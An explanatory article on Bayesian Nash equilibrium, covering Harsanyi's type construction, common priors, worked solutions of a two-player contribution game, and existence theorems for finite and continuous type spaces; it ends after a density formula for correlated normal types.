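# Bayesian Nash equilibrium with private types: when it is well defined and when it fails

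## What a Bayesian game is

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who affect one another's results and may each know something relevant that the others do not. For example, a bidder knows what a painting is worth to them but not what it is worth to a rival, and a firm knows its own costs but can only estimate its competitor's. Each player has a probability distribution over what they don't know and picks the action with the best expected result.

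The standard solution for such a game is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player has a plan that specifies an action for everything they might privately know, and no player expects to gain by changing their own plan while the others keep theirs. This extends Nash equilibrium, which applies the same idea to games in which everyone knows everyone's preferences. John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in three papers of 1967 and 1968, and received the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for showing how to analyse them. The Nobel Foundation, in *John C. Harsanyi*, credits this work with giving the economics of information its theoretical foundation.

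### The regress of beliefs

Until the 1960s, game theorists worked almost entirely on games of complete information, in which every player knows all the rules, including every other player's payoffs (how much that player values each outcome). Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered this a serious gap because people in markets, politics and war often know much less. He blamed the slow progress on games of incomplete information on an infinite regress of players' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

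Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The price firm 1 should charge depends on firm 2's price, which depends on firm 2's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about those costs. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief. It also needs a belief about what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and the sequence has no natural end. The first belief is a probability distribution over payoffs, the second a distribution over such distributions, and the third a distribution over those. Game theorists call the whole sequence a belief hierarchy. With ten players instead of two, each needs nine beliefs about the others' payoffs and 81 about the others' beliefs. Harsanyi granted that Robert Aumann had shown how to define belief hierarchies rigorously, but complained that they remained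 far too cumbersome to work with.

### Harsanyi's construction

Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that standard methods can analyse. He first turned every kind of ignorance into ignorance about payoffs. For example, if firm 1 does not know whether firm 2 can open a second factory, the modeller can give firm 2 that option in every case and assign it a very large loss in the cases where opening the factory is impossible. Firm 2 will never choose the option in those cases, so the list of actions can be the same in every case and known to everyone.

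Next he combined everything a player privately knows into one object, the player's type. A firm's type includes its costs, its finances and what it has found out about its rival. A type therefore covers both preferences and beliefs, or "tastes and thoughts", as Battigalli (2023) puts it in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*. Two types of the same player may have the same tastes and differ only in what they believe about the other side.

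Finally, Harsanyi supposed that chance draws a type for every player at the start from a joint probability distribution, called the prior, that all of them know. Each player sees only their own type. The players now know all the rules, including the odds, and lack only the full result of a random draw. Poker players are in the same position, since they know the deck but not each other's cards. Game theorists call this imperfect information, and they had already studied it at length by 1967.

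Harsanyi explicitly called it a postulate that the new game can replace the original one. He argued that a player who maximises expected payoff treats a subjective probability of 0.3 exactly like a known frequency of 0.3, so if all the numbers match, the player should choose the same way in both games. In the second of the three papers, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), he showed that every Nash equilibrium of the new game yields an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

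### The contribution game

In a small example of a Bayesian game, two players decide simultaneously and without talking whether to pay for something both would enjoy. Both get 1 if at least one contributes and 0 otherwise. A contributor pays a private cost of either 0.3 (low) or 0.8 (high), in full even if the other also contributes. Each cost is low with probability p, independently of the other. Polborn (2024), in *Static games of incomplete information*, uses a version in which costs vary over a continuous range, and illustrates it with two drivers who reach the scene of an accident on an unlit road at the same time. Both want the victim to get help, but each has a private cost of calling for it.

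With c₁ and c₂ for the two costs, and player 1's payoff first, the results are:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 1 − c₁, 1 − c₂ | 1 − c₁, 1 |
| Player 1 does not | 1, 1 − c₂ | 0, 0 |

Even the high cost is below 1, so each player would rather pay than have neither pay, but would most like the other to pay.

The five parts of a Bayesian game are all here:

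| Part | In the contribution game |
|---|---|
| Players | Two |
| Actions | Contribute, or not |
| Types | A cost of 0.3 or a cost of 0.8 |
| Prior | p² for two low costs, p(1 − p) for each of the two mixed pairs, (1 − p)² for two high costs |
| Payoffs | The entries of the table above, with the actual costs filled in |

Everything in this list is common knowledge, as Brown University's course notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) make explicit. Both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. This includes the number p. The two costs that chance drew are private, and each player sees only one of them.

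A strategy in a Bayesian game is a rule that assigns an action to every type the player might have. With two types and two actions there are four such rules: always contribute, never contribute, contribute only at a low cost, and contribute only at a high cost. A player may also randomise. Player 1's rule must cover both types, even though player 1 already knows their own cost, because player 2 doesn't know it and has to weigh what each type would do.

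### Three stages

The same strategies have a different expected payoff depending on how much a player knows when they work it out. Game theorists distinguish three stages: ex ante, before anyone learns a type; interim, when each player knows only their own; and ex post, when all the types are known. Take p = 0.5 and suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that both players contribute only when their cost is low. Player 1's payoff is then:

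| Stage | Player 1 knows | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Neither cost | 0.6 |
| Interim | Own cost | 0.7 if it is low, 0.5 if it is high |
| Ex post | Both costs | 0.7 if own cost is low; if own cost is high, 1 when the other's is low and 0 when it is high |

Player 1 decides at the interim stage, knowing their own cost but not which payoff staying out will bring. A high-cost player 1 who stays out is equally likely to get 1, without bearing the cost, or 0.

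The ex ante stage is usually a fiction. No firm ever existed without its own costs and then learned them, and few people remember a time before they had their preferences. Battigalli calls the opening draw a metaphor, with which the analyst claims only that, for equilibrium purposes, it is as if the players had started out equally ignorant. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, likewise notes that a researcher who models incomplete information often has no actual ex ante stage to describe. Harsanyi also offered a more literal reading of the prior, as the beliefs of an outside observer who knows everything the players know in common and none of their private information.

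Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version of the model in which players always know their own type. Each type is a separate player, so the contribution game has four players, a low-cost and a high-cost candidate for each of the two roles. Each candidate chooses an action. A lottery then selects one candidate for each role, and only the selected candidates' actions count. Harsanyi regarded this version as essentially equivalent to his own, although it adds some fictitious players.

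### How a type carries beliefs

In the contribution game, the players' costs are drawn independently, so a player's own cost gives no information about the other's. Whatever cost player 1 draws, the probability that player 2 has a low cost is still p. This would fail if, for example, a storm raised the cost of stopping for both drivers.

Let chance draw two low costs with probability 0.4, two high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the mixed pairs with probability 0.1. Before learning anything, player 1 gives player 2 a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 of having a low cost. Now player 1 learns that their own cost is low. Two of the four pairs drop out, the remaining two have weights 0.4 and 0.1, and Bayes' rule divides the weight of the pair in question by the total that is left:

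P(player 2 low | player 1 low) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

For a high-cost player 1, the same calculation gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. In general, the probability of the other player's type given one's own is the prior probability of the two types together divided by the prior probability of one's own. This works only if one's own type has positive prior probability, a condition Battigalli includes in the definition. When costs can take any value in a range, each exact value has probability zero, so the rule needs more careful handling.

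Beliefs about beliefs can now be calculated. A low-cost player 2 can run the same calculation and conclude that, with probability 0.8, player 1 has a low cost and so believes with probability 0.8 that player 2's cost is low. With probability 0.2, player 1 has a high cost and believes with probability only 0.2 that player 2's cost is low. Another round gives beliefs about those beliefs. Harsanyi's infinite regress remains, but four numbers generate every level of it, so the levels don't have to be specified separately.

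An analyst may also assign each type its beliefs directly. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, does so with a four-row table in an example where each player has two types and is unsure whether a fact about the other is a or b. One type of player 1 is certain that the fact about player 2 is a. It is also certain that player 2 thinks a and b are equally likely for player 1, and that player 2 sees a 50 percent chance that player 1 is 70 percent sure the fact about player 2 is b.

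Harsanyi's construction would be of limited use if it could not represent some states of mind. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, modeled the infinite hierarchies formally and showed that the model leads back to a Bayesian game, which a game with finitely many states can approximate. Siniscalchi explains that the hierarchies must be coherent, meaning that a player's beliefs at one level may not contradict their beliefs at another, and that the players must also be certain of each other's coherence. Roger Myerson concludes in his 1991 textbook, excerpted in *Bayesian games* (2010), that nobody will ever prove that a given conflict cannot be described by any Bayesian game, however complicated. But a type space rich enough for a real conflict may be far too large for anyone to specify or solve.

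### Where the beliefs come from

Players have a common prior when a single distribution over all the types produces every player's beliefs by conditioning on that player's own type. Their beliefs can then differ only because they have learned different things. The storm example has a common prior by construction. Siniscalchi's example has no common prior that gives every type positive probability, because one type of player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to a type of player 1 who is certain of facing a different type of player 2.

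In Manea's general definition, each type has a belief, and a game may or may not have a common prior. The Brown notes include a common prior in the definition but describe it as a strong assumption. Harsanyi called games with a common prior "consistent". In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he argued that analysts should use a consistent model unless they have a special reason not to, though this advice is still disputed.

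A game has private values if each player's payoff depends only on the players' actions and that player's own type. Values are interdependent if another player's type also enters the payoff directly. Harsanyi's model allows both. The contribution game has private values, because player 2's cost matters to player 1 only by affecting whether player 2 contributes. Values would be interdependent if player 2 had seen smoke coming from the wrecked car and player 1 had not. The benefit of a call would then depend on something only player 2 knows, and player 1 would want that information even if player 2's action were already fixed. Private values don't require independent types. In the storm example, the drivers' costs are positively correlated, but each driver's payoff still depends only on their own cost and on what both drivers do.

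### Hidden preferences are the standard case

Harsanyi developed Bayesian games for situations in which players know only the distribution of other people's preferences, so being unable to observe those preferences is not alone a reason to give up Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Bayesian Nash equilibrium can fail for several reasons. With infinitely many types, or with payoffs that jump when one bid barely exceeds another, a game may have no equilibrium. Players may hold different priors, or share one without knowing it, and in some situations nobody can defend any prior. Equilibrium also requires each player to predict correctly what every type of every other player will do, which takes much more than knowing how common each type is. Battigalli writes of players who can somehow "divinate" one another's decision rules, and players who see too little of past play may never learn them. Preferences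 may themselves evolve, and which ones survive can depend on whether other players can observe them. Finally, the definition varies one player's action while holding everyone else's strategy fixed, which is the wrong calculation for agents who treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

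## Defining the equilibrium and finding it when types are finite

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type's action is the best one for it, given its beliefs and the others' strategies. To write this as a formula, let tᵢ stand for player i's type, t₋ᵢ for everyone else's types and P for the prior. Then P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the probability that type tᵢ attaches to the others having types t₋ᵢ. Player i's strategy sᵢ assigns an action sᵢ(tᵢ), possibly a random one, to each type, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. When the others follow their strategies s₋ᵢ, action a gives type tᵢ an expected payoff of

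Vᵢ(a | tᵢ) = Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the types the others might have. A strategy profile, meaning one strategy for each player, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if

Vᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ) | tᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(a | tᵢ) for every player i, every type tᵢ and every action a.

This is the interim condition, since each player compares actions knowing only their own type. It uses only the types' beliefs, so it still makes sense when the players' priors differ.

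The ex ante condition compares whole strategies before anyone learns a type. Player i's expected payoff is then an average over all type profiles t:

Uᵢ(sᵢ) = Σ P(t) · uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t)

and the condition is that Uᵢ(sᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(s′ᵢ) for every player i and every other strategy s′ᵢ. Wolitzky (2024), in *Fundamental Solution Concepts*, treats the two conditions as Nash equilibrium in two different games. In the ex ante game the original players each choose a complete strategy. In the interim game the types are the players, and each chooses one action.

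### Why the two conditions agree

The ex ante payoff is an average of the interim payoffs, weighted by how likely each type is:

Uᵢ(sᵢ) = Σ P(tᵢ) · Vᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ) | tᵢ)

If every type plays a best response, no other strategy can raise any term of this sum, so the interim condition implies the ex ante one.

For the other direction, suppose that some type tᵢ could gain g > 0 by switching to another action. If player i makes this switch at tᵢ and keeps every other type's action the same, the ex ante payoff rises by P(tᵢ) · g. This is positive if tᵢ has positive probability, so the original strategy was not an ex ante equilibrium strategy. The argument requires that the player can change one type's action alone, because an inequality between two averages does not by itself imply an inequality between each pair of terms. The proof in Brown University's *Bayesian games* skips this step.

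The contribution game at p = 0.5 shows the agreement in numbers. If player 2 contributes only at a low cost, player 1's four rules have these payoffs:

| Player 1's rule | Payoff at low cost | Payoff at high cost | Ex ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute only at low cost | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Never contribute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always contribute | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Contribute only at high cost | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

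The first rule has the highest average because it has the highest entry in each of the two columns before it.

The agreement holds for exact equilibrium only, since a rare type can make a large mistake at little cost to its player's average.

### Types with probability zero

When P(tᵢ) is zero, the action of type tᵢ does not affect the ex ante payoff. Suppose p = 1, so both players certainly have the low cost, and player 2 always contributes while a low-cost player 1 never does. Player 1's strategy must still include an action for the high cost of 0.8, and the ex ante condition allows any action there. The interim condition requires a high-cost player 1 to stay out, because staying out gives 1 and contributing gives 0.2.

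MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* uses the stricter definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which requires every type to play a best reply, even a type with probability zero. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the beliefs of a zero-probability type, so the modeller has to specify them. When costs are independent, the natural choice is to give that type the same belief about the opponent as any other type.

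In a finite game with a common prior, the difference between the two definitions hardly matters. A modeller can take an ex ante equilibrium and change the strategies of the zero-probability types to best replies. Types with positive probability put no weight on those types, so their best replies don't change. Wolitzky notes that the two definitions coincide "almost surely", meaning except in cases of total probability zero. Harsanyi included the same exception in his version of the result. The exception becomes more troublesome when costs vary over a continuous range.

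Harsanyi still preferred interim payoffs, because players know their own type when they choose. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* he gave a numerical example of a cooperative game, where players can make binding agreements, that the ex ante form misrepresents. That form treats the players as committing themselves before they learn their types rather than after. In a finite game where every type has positive probability, both forms give the same equilibria.

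### Why a finite game always has an equilibrium

Every Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions has at least one Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The proof turns the game into one of complete information, applies a theorem John Nash published in 1950, and translates the result back. *Bayesian Equilibrium Existence Proof* writes out the steps for two players with two types each.

1. Make each type of each player a separate player, as Selten did, with the same actions as before. The contribution game then has four players.
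2. Give each new player the interim payoff Vᵢ of the type it represents. For low-cost player 1, this is p times the payoff against low-cost player 2's action, plus 1 − p times the payoff against high-cost player 2's action. High-cost player 1's action does not enter, because the two can never both be present.
3. Apply Nash's theorem, which states that every finite game of complete information has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The four new players therefore have a profile of actions, possibly random, from which none of them gains by deviating.
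4. Combine the new players' actions into strategies for the original ones. Player 1 does at a low cost what low-cost player 1 did, and at a high cost what high-cost player 1 did. No new player could gain by deviating, so no type can, which is the interim condition.

Wolitzky derives Nash's theorem from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each profile of mixed actions has a set of best replies, which are the profiles in which every player best-replies to it. A profile that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium, because each player is best-replying to the others. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a profile exists if the sets meet three conditions. Each set must be nonempty, which holds because a player with finitely many actions always has a best one. Each set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, which holds because a mixture of two equally good actions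 is just as good. Finally, if a sequence of profiles converges and a sequence of best replies to them also converges, the limit of the replies must be a best reply to the limit of the profiles. This holds because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities.

Selten's own version differs in giving zero to the candidates the lottery does not select, so a candidate's expected payoff is the interim payoff multiplied by the chance of selection. Harsanyi pointed out that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number changes no decision. If the chance of selection is zero, though, the candidate gets zero from every action and is indifferent among them, so this version, like the ex ante condition, does not restrict what that candidate does.

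*Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information* uses this construction to show that the Bayesian equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate games against each of the other players. For instance, low-cost player 1 plays one game against low-cost player 2 and another against high-cost player 2, with payoffs weighted by p and 1 − p. Methods for solving polymatrix games therefore also find Bayesian equilibria.

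### The equilibrium may have to be random

Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a thief has hidden a stolen object either inside a car or in its trunk, and a policeman can search only one of them. If the thief is sure to use one place, the policeman will search it, and the thief will then want to use the other. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each place with probability 1/2. This is a game of complete information, but it also counts as a Bayesian game in which each player has a single type.

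Private preferences can make randomising unnecessary. In a second version, 100 thieves and 100 policemen are paired at random. Every thief gets a private extra payoff from using the trunk, positive for 50 of them and negative for the other 50, and the same is true of the policemen. In one equilibrium, each player follows this private taste. A thief then faces a policeman who is equally likely to search either place, so only the thief's taste makes one place better for him than the other. An outside observer sees the same frequencies as before, although nobody randomises. Harsanyi's purification theorem generalises the example by interpreting mixed equilibria as the result of slight private differences in payoffs.

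### Solving the contribution game

In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same strategy. Let x be the probability that a low-cost type contributes and y the probability that a high-cost type does. Each player then expects the other to contribute with probability

q = p·x + (1 − p)·y

A player with cost c gets 1 − c for certain by contributing. By staying out, the player gets 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so q on average. The player therefore does better by contributing if q < 1 − c and by staying out if q > 1 − c, and is indifferent if q = 1 − c. The threshold 1 − c is 0.7 for a low-cost player and 0.2 for a high-cost player.

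When p = 0.5, the strategy x = 1, y = 0 gives q = 0.5. A low-cost type gets 0.7 from contributing and 0.5 from staying out, so it contributes. A high-cost type gets 0.2 from contributing and 0.5 from staying out, so it stays out. Both types do what the strategy prescribes, so it is an equilibrium. The same strategy is an equilibrium for every p from 0.2 to 0.7.

It fails at p = 0.8. If every low-cost type contributed, q would be 0.8, and a low-cost type would prefer the 0.8 from staying out to the 0.7 from contributing. If no low-cost type contributed, q would be at most 0.2, and they would all want to contribute. Low-cost types must therefore randomise, which requires them to be indifferent, so q = 0.7. High-cost types then stay out, because they would get only 0.2 from contributing. The probability x that a low-cost type contributes therefore satisfies 0.8x = 0.7, so x = 0.875.

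At p = 0.1 the pattern fails for the opposite reason. If only low-cost types contributed, q would be 0.1, and a high-cost type would get 0.2 by contributing but only 0.1 by staying out. If all high-cost types contributed too, q would be 1 and they would all prefer to stay out. High-cost types must therefore be indifferent, which requires q = 0.2. Low-cost types then always contribute, because they get 0.7 by contributing and 0.2 by staying out. High-cost types contribute with probability y, where 0.1 + 0.9·y = 0.2, so y = 1/9.

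| p | Low-cost type contributes | High-cost type contributes | q | At least one contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always | With probability 1/9 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | Always | Never | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | With probability 0.875 | Never | 0.7 | 91% |

When p = 0.8, low-cost types contribute with probability 0.875 in equilibrium, which keeps the other player's low-cost type indifferent. A low-cost player gets 0.7 whether or not they contribute, so they have no reason of their own to pick that probability. But if low-cost types contributed more often, no low-cost player would want to contribute, and if they contributed less often, every low-cost player would.

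Economists call this kind of game a volunteer's dilemma. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, study it with private costs and groups of any size. They find that as a group grows, the chance of getting a volunteer can rise and then fall, while average welfare always rises. The contribution game behaves this way at p = 0.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, the probability that at least one player contributes is 0.75 in a group of two, about 0.84 in a group of three and about 0.80 in a group of four. A low-cost player's expected payoff is 0.7 in all three groups. A high-cost player's is 0.5 in the group of two and 0.7 in the larger groups, where the player has more people to rely on and no reason to contribute.

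### Which equilibrium?

The contribution game has other equilibria too. Suppose player 1 contributes at either cost and player 2 never does. Player 1 gets 0.7 by contributing at the low cost and 0.2 at the high cost, and would get 0 by staying out. Player 2 gets 1 by staying out and could get at most 0.7 by contributing. No type can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, and swapping the players' roles gives another. Both are equilibria for every p because these payoffs don't depend on p.

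At p = 0.5 there are also two equilibria in which the players use different strategies and randomise. In one, player 1 always contributes when their cost is low and contributes with probability 0.4 when it is high, so their overall probability of contributing is 0.7. Player 2 contributes with probability 0.4 when their cost is low and never when it is high, for an overall probability of 0.2. High-cost player 1 and low-cost player 2 are then indifferent between contributing and not contributing. The other equilibrium swaps the players' roles, so the game has five equilibria in all.

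The equilibria can have very different outcomes. In the symmetric one at p = 0.5, each driver has an ex ante payoff of 0.6, and nobody calls for help a quarter of the time. In the equilibrium where player 1 always calls, the victim always gets help and the two payoffs total 1.45 instead of 1.2, but player 1 gets only 0.45 while player 2 gets 1. Player 1 also calls even when player 1's cost is 0.8 and player 2's is only 0.3.

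A Bayesian game can have more than one equilibrium even when all the players want the same thing. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes *Bayesian games* describe three medical experts who all want a patient to get the right one of two treatments, which they choose by majority vote. Each has examined the patient separately and reached a conclusion that is correct with the same probability, above 1/2. If that probability is 0.8, it is an equilibrium for all three to vote for what they found, and the patient then gets the right treatment 89.6 percent of the time. It is also an equilibrium for all three to vote for the first treatment regardless of what they found. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently, and the patient gets the right treatment half the time.

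The existence proof does not help to choose among equilibria, since a fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one but gives no reason for players to arrive at any particular one. Symmetry is a reasonable guide when two drivers are strangers with no way of telling who should go first, but a poor one when something visible suggests who should, such as one driver's paramedic uniform.

Efficiency also doesn't reliably predict which equilibrium will be played. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace study a version of the game with one pure equilibrium for each possible volunteer. Players revise their strategies over time and usually, but not always, switch to the better action. In the long run, the volunteer may not be the player with the lowest cost, because a player with a relatively high cost may be more stable in the role.

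### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one:

1. Write down what every type of every player does, including the types that did not occur.
2. Take one type and calculate its beliefs about the others' types, conditioning on the type itself.
3. Combine those beliefs with the others' strategies to get the expected payoff of each of the type's actions.
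4. Check that every action the type uses has the highest payoff. If the type randomises, all the actions it uses must tie.
5. Repeat for every other type of every player. One failure is enough to reject the profile.

It is enough to test deviations to single actions, because the payoff of a random action is an average of the payoffs of the actions it mixes. Each type can also be checked separately, without comparing whole strategies. A player with ten types and two actions has 1,024 pure strategies, but the procedure requires only 20 expected payoffs for that player, one for each type and action.

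When there is no proposed equilibrium to check, dominance can help find one. MIT OpenCourseWare solves an example by first finding the types with one best action whatever the others do. In that example, those types are probable enough to determine the best actions of the remaining types.

The second step is easy to skip when every calculation so far has used independent types. In the storm example, each driver's cost is still low half the time, but a low-cost driver expects a low-cost partner with probability 0.8, not 0.5. The equilibrium for p = 0.5, in which only low-cost types contribute, fails here because a low-cost driver would get 0.8 from staying out and 0.7 from contributing. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, both types randomise, with a low-cost driver contributing with probability 13/15 and a high-cost driver with probability 1/30.

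Another common error is to best-reply to the average type. At p = 0.8 the average cost is 0.4, and if two players were both known to have that cost, each would contribute with probability 0.6 in the symmetric equilibrium. A low-cost player who expects 0.6 will contribute for certain, because it is below 0.7, the probability at which she is indifferent. But if all low-cost players do this, each player contributes with probability 0.8, and a low-cost player would have done better to stay out. The correct method is to find each type's action first and then average the actions.

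Players can also mistakenly average over their own types. Polborn stresses that each type, not each player, chooses a best reply. If p = 0.5 and the opponent contributes only at a low cost, a player who looks only at their own average cost of 0.55 will compare a payoff of 0.45 from contributing with 0.5 from not contributing, and will never contribute. That plan has an ex ante payoff of 0.5, while contributing only at a low cost would give 0.6.

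The opposite error is to forget the types a player could have had but didn't, which the other players still have to take into account. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two players in a dispute each choose to fight or yield. Player 2 is either strong or weak, and only player 2 knows which. Player 1 gets −1 from fighting a strong player 2 who fights back, 1 from fighting in every other case, and 0 from yielding. A strong player 2 always fights, while a weak one wants to fight only if player 1 yields.

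Suppose player 2 is weak, but player 1 believes that player 2 is strong with probability 0.6. If player 1 fights, the expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 when the weak type yields and no more than that when the weak type fights, so player 1 yields. The weak player 2 therefore fights and wins. A weak player 2 who left the strong type out of the analysis would expect player 1 to fight, and would yield even though player 1 was going to yield.

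## Infinitely many types: conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Modellers often let a cost or a valuation take any value in a range. Suppose each player's cost in the contribution game can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, with every value equally likely and the two costs independent. As before, a player with cost c contributes if c is below 1 − q, where q is the probability that the other contributes. If both players use the same cutoff k, then q = (k − 0.3)/0.5. Substituting this into k = 1 − q gives k = 8/15, or about 0.533, so each player contributes with probability 7/15, or about 0.467. Nobody needs to randomise, since only a player with a cost of exactly 8/15 is indifferent. In each of two other equilibria, one player always contributes and the other never does.

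A short calculation gives the equilibria here. For a game that can't be solved by hand, a modeller needs a theorem to know that an equilibrium exists, and the theorem for finite games does not apply when there are infinitely many types.

### Why the finite proof breaks

The proof for finitely many types treats each type as a separate player and applies Nash's theorem, which requires finitely many players. With infinitely many types, a modeller can instead keep the two original players and let each choose a whole strategy, but a strategy must then specify an action for each of infinitely many possible costs. Kim and Yannelis (1997), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games with Infinitely Many Players*, credit Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber with noticing that Nash's usual fixed-point argument does not work in this case.

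The argument requires the set of strategies to be compact, meaning that every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy. It also requires expected payoffs to be continuous, so that when strategies converge, their payoffs converge to the payoff of the limit. Both properties always hold in a finite game, where a strategy is a finite list of probabilities.

With a continuum of costs, compactness of the strategy set and continuity of payoffs conflict. Divide the range of costs into 2n equal slices and suppose a player contributes in every second slice. As n grows, a player with a cost of 0.6123, for example, keeps switching between contributing and staying out. If convergence means that the action settles down at almost every cost, no subsequence of these strategies converges, so the set of strategies isn't compact. A looser definition requires only that the average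 action over each range of costs settles down. Under that definition, the strategies converge to contributing with probability 1/2 at every cost, and the set is compact. But the looser the definition, the more sequences converge, and the harder it is for payoffs to be continuous along all of them.

When both players use the alternating strategy and their costs are independent, the probability that at least one contributes is 75 percent for every n and in the limit. If they always have the same cost, they contribute in exactly the same slices, so the probability is only 50 percent for every n. In the limit, however, each player randomises independently, so the probability jumps to 75 percent and expected payoffs jump too.

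### The conditions of the main theorem

Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, excluded such jumps by restricting the prior. Weber, in *Bob Weber's Memories*, describes the result as the first relatively general existence theorem for games with continuous type distributions. It has three main conditions:

1. Every player's set of actions is compact. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints, and a finite set always is.
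2. For any given types, payoffs are continuous in the actions, so a small change in what anyone does has a small effect on everyone's payoff. This also holds automatically when the actions are finite in number. It fails in most auctions, where a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into the winner.
3. Information is absolutely continuous.

The third condition compares the prior P with an imaginary lottery that draws each player's type independently from that player's own marginal distribution, Pᵢ. Any set of type profiles that has probability zero in the imaginary lottery must also have probability zero under P. Equivalently, there must be a density f such that, for every event E,

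P(E) = ∫ f(t) dP₁(t₁) … dPₙ(tₙ), with the integral taken over E.

The profile t is f(t) times as likely under the prior as under independent draws. In the storm example, two low costs have probability 0.4 under the prior and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under independent draws, so f is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. It is also 1.6 for two high costs, and 0.4 for each mixed pair.

Milgrom and Weber also assumed a uniform version of continuity. Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2025), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, point out that this follows from the other assumptions, so a modeller doesn't have to check it separately.

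### How the proof works

1. **Rewrite strategies as distributions.** Draw a player's type, apply the player's strategy, and write down the pair of type and action. The strategy determines a joint distribution over such pairs, which Milgrom and Weber call a distributional strategy. The types in it must follow the marginal Pᵢ, because players can't choose their types. Conditioning the joint distribution on the type recovers the original strategy, except perhaps at a set of types with probability zero.

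2. **Show that the set is compact.** Convergence now has the looser meaning, under which the alternating strategies converge to randomising. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*, do this step concretely for two players with types between 0 and 1 and finitely many actions. They record, for each action, how much of it a player takes in total across all types up to θ. This total never falls as θ rises, and Helly's selection theorem gives any sequence of such functions a subsequence that converges at every point.

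3. **Move the prior into the payoffs.** With μᵢ for player i's distributional strategy, the expected payoff is

   Uᵢ(μ) = ∫ uᵢ(a; t) · f(t) dμ₁(t₁, a₁) … dμₙ(tₙ, aₙ)

The correlation between types appears only in the density f, which multiplies the payoff, so we can treat the players as drawing their types independently and having payoffs uᵢ · f. If each player's strategy converges, the product of the independent distributions converges too, and so does the expected payoff. Huang and Zhu make this step easier by assuming that payoffs and the density are continuous in types. The general proof does not need this assumption, because each player's type distribution stays fixed along the sequence and continuous functions can approximate uᵢ · f closely enough.

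4. **Apply a fixed-point theorem.** The set of distributions is compact, and the expected payoff is continuous and linear in a player's own distribution, so best replies meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem as they did in the finite game. The theorem extends to infinite-dimensional sets of this kind.

The formula in step 3 requires a density. There is none when two players always have the same cost, which is why their payoffs could jump.

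The proof shows that an ex ante equilibrium exists. The set of types that could gain by deviating has probability zero, so switching those types to best replies gives an interim equilibrium too, as in a finite game. Jacobovic and colleagues state that exact ex ante and interim equilibria are equivalent under a technical completeness condition. Their definition of interim equilibrium allows the best-reply condition to fail on a set of types with probability zero.

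Milgrom and Weber also proved existence theorems for pure equilibria and for pure epsilon-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount epsilon by changing strategy. Another of their theorems describes how the set of equilibria changes with the parameters of a game. Weber also mentions that pure strategies can come arbitrarily close to every distributional strategy. For example, the alternating strategy with enough slices closely imitates a coin toss at every cost.

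Three years later, Balder (1988) proved a stronger theorem in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, working directly with ordinary strategies, which give each type a possibly random action. Einy and Haimanko (2020) note in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential* that Balder also removed every topological assumption on the type sets. Milgrom and Weber had required a notion of distance between types. With Balder's theorem, a type can be a medical history or a full belief hierarchy, and the modeller doesn't have to say which types are close to each other.

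### Testing for a density

Independent types pass the test because the prior is then identical to the imaginary lottery, so f = 1 everywhere. Finite and countable type sets also pass, however strongly the types are correlated, because f is a ratio of two probabilities, as in the storm example.

Correlated normal types pass too. For two types with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, dividing the joint density by the product of the two separate densities gives

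f(t₁, t₂) = exp[(2r·t₁t₂ − r²t₁² − r²t₂²) / (2(1 − r²))] / √(1 − r²)

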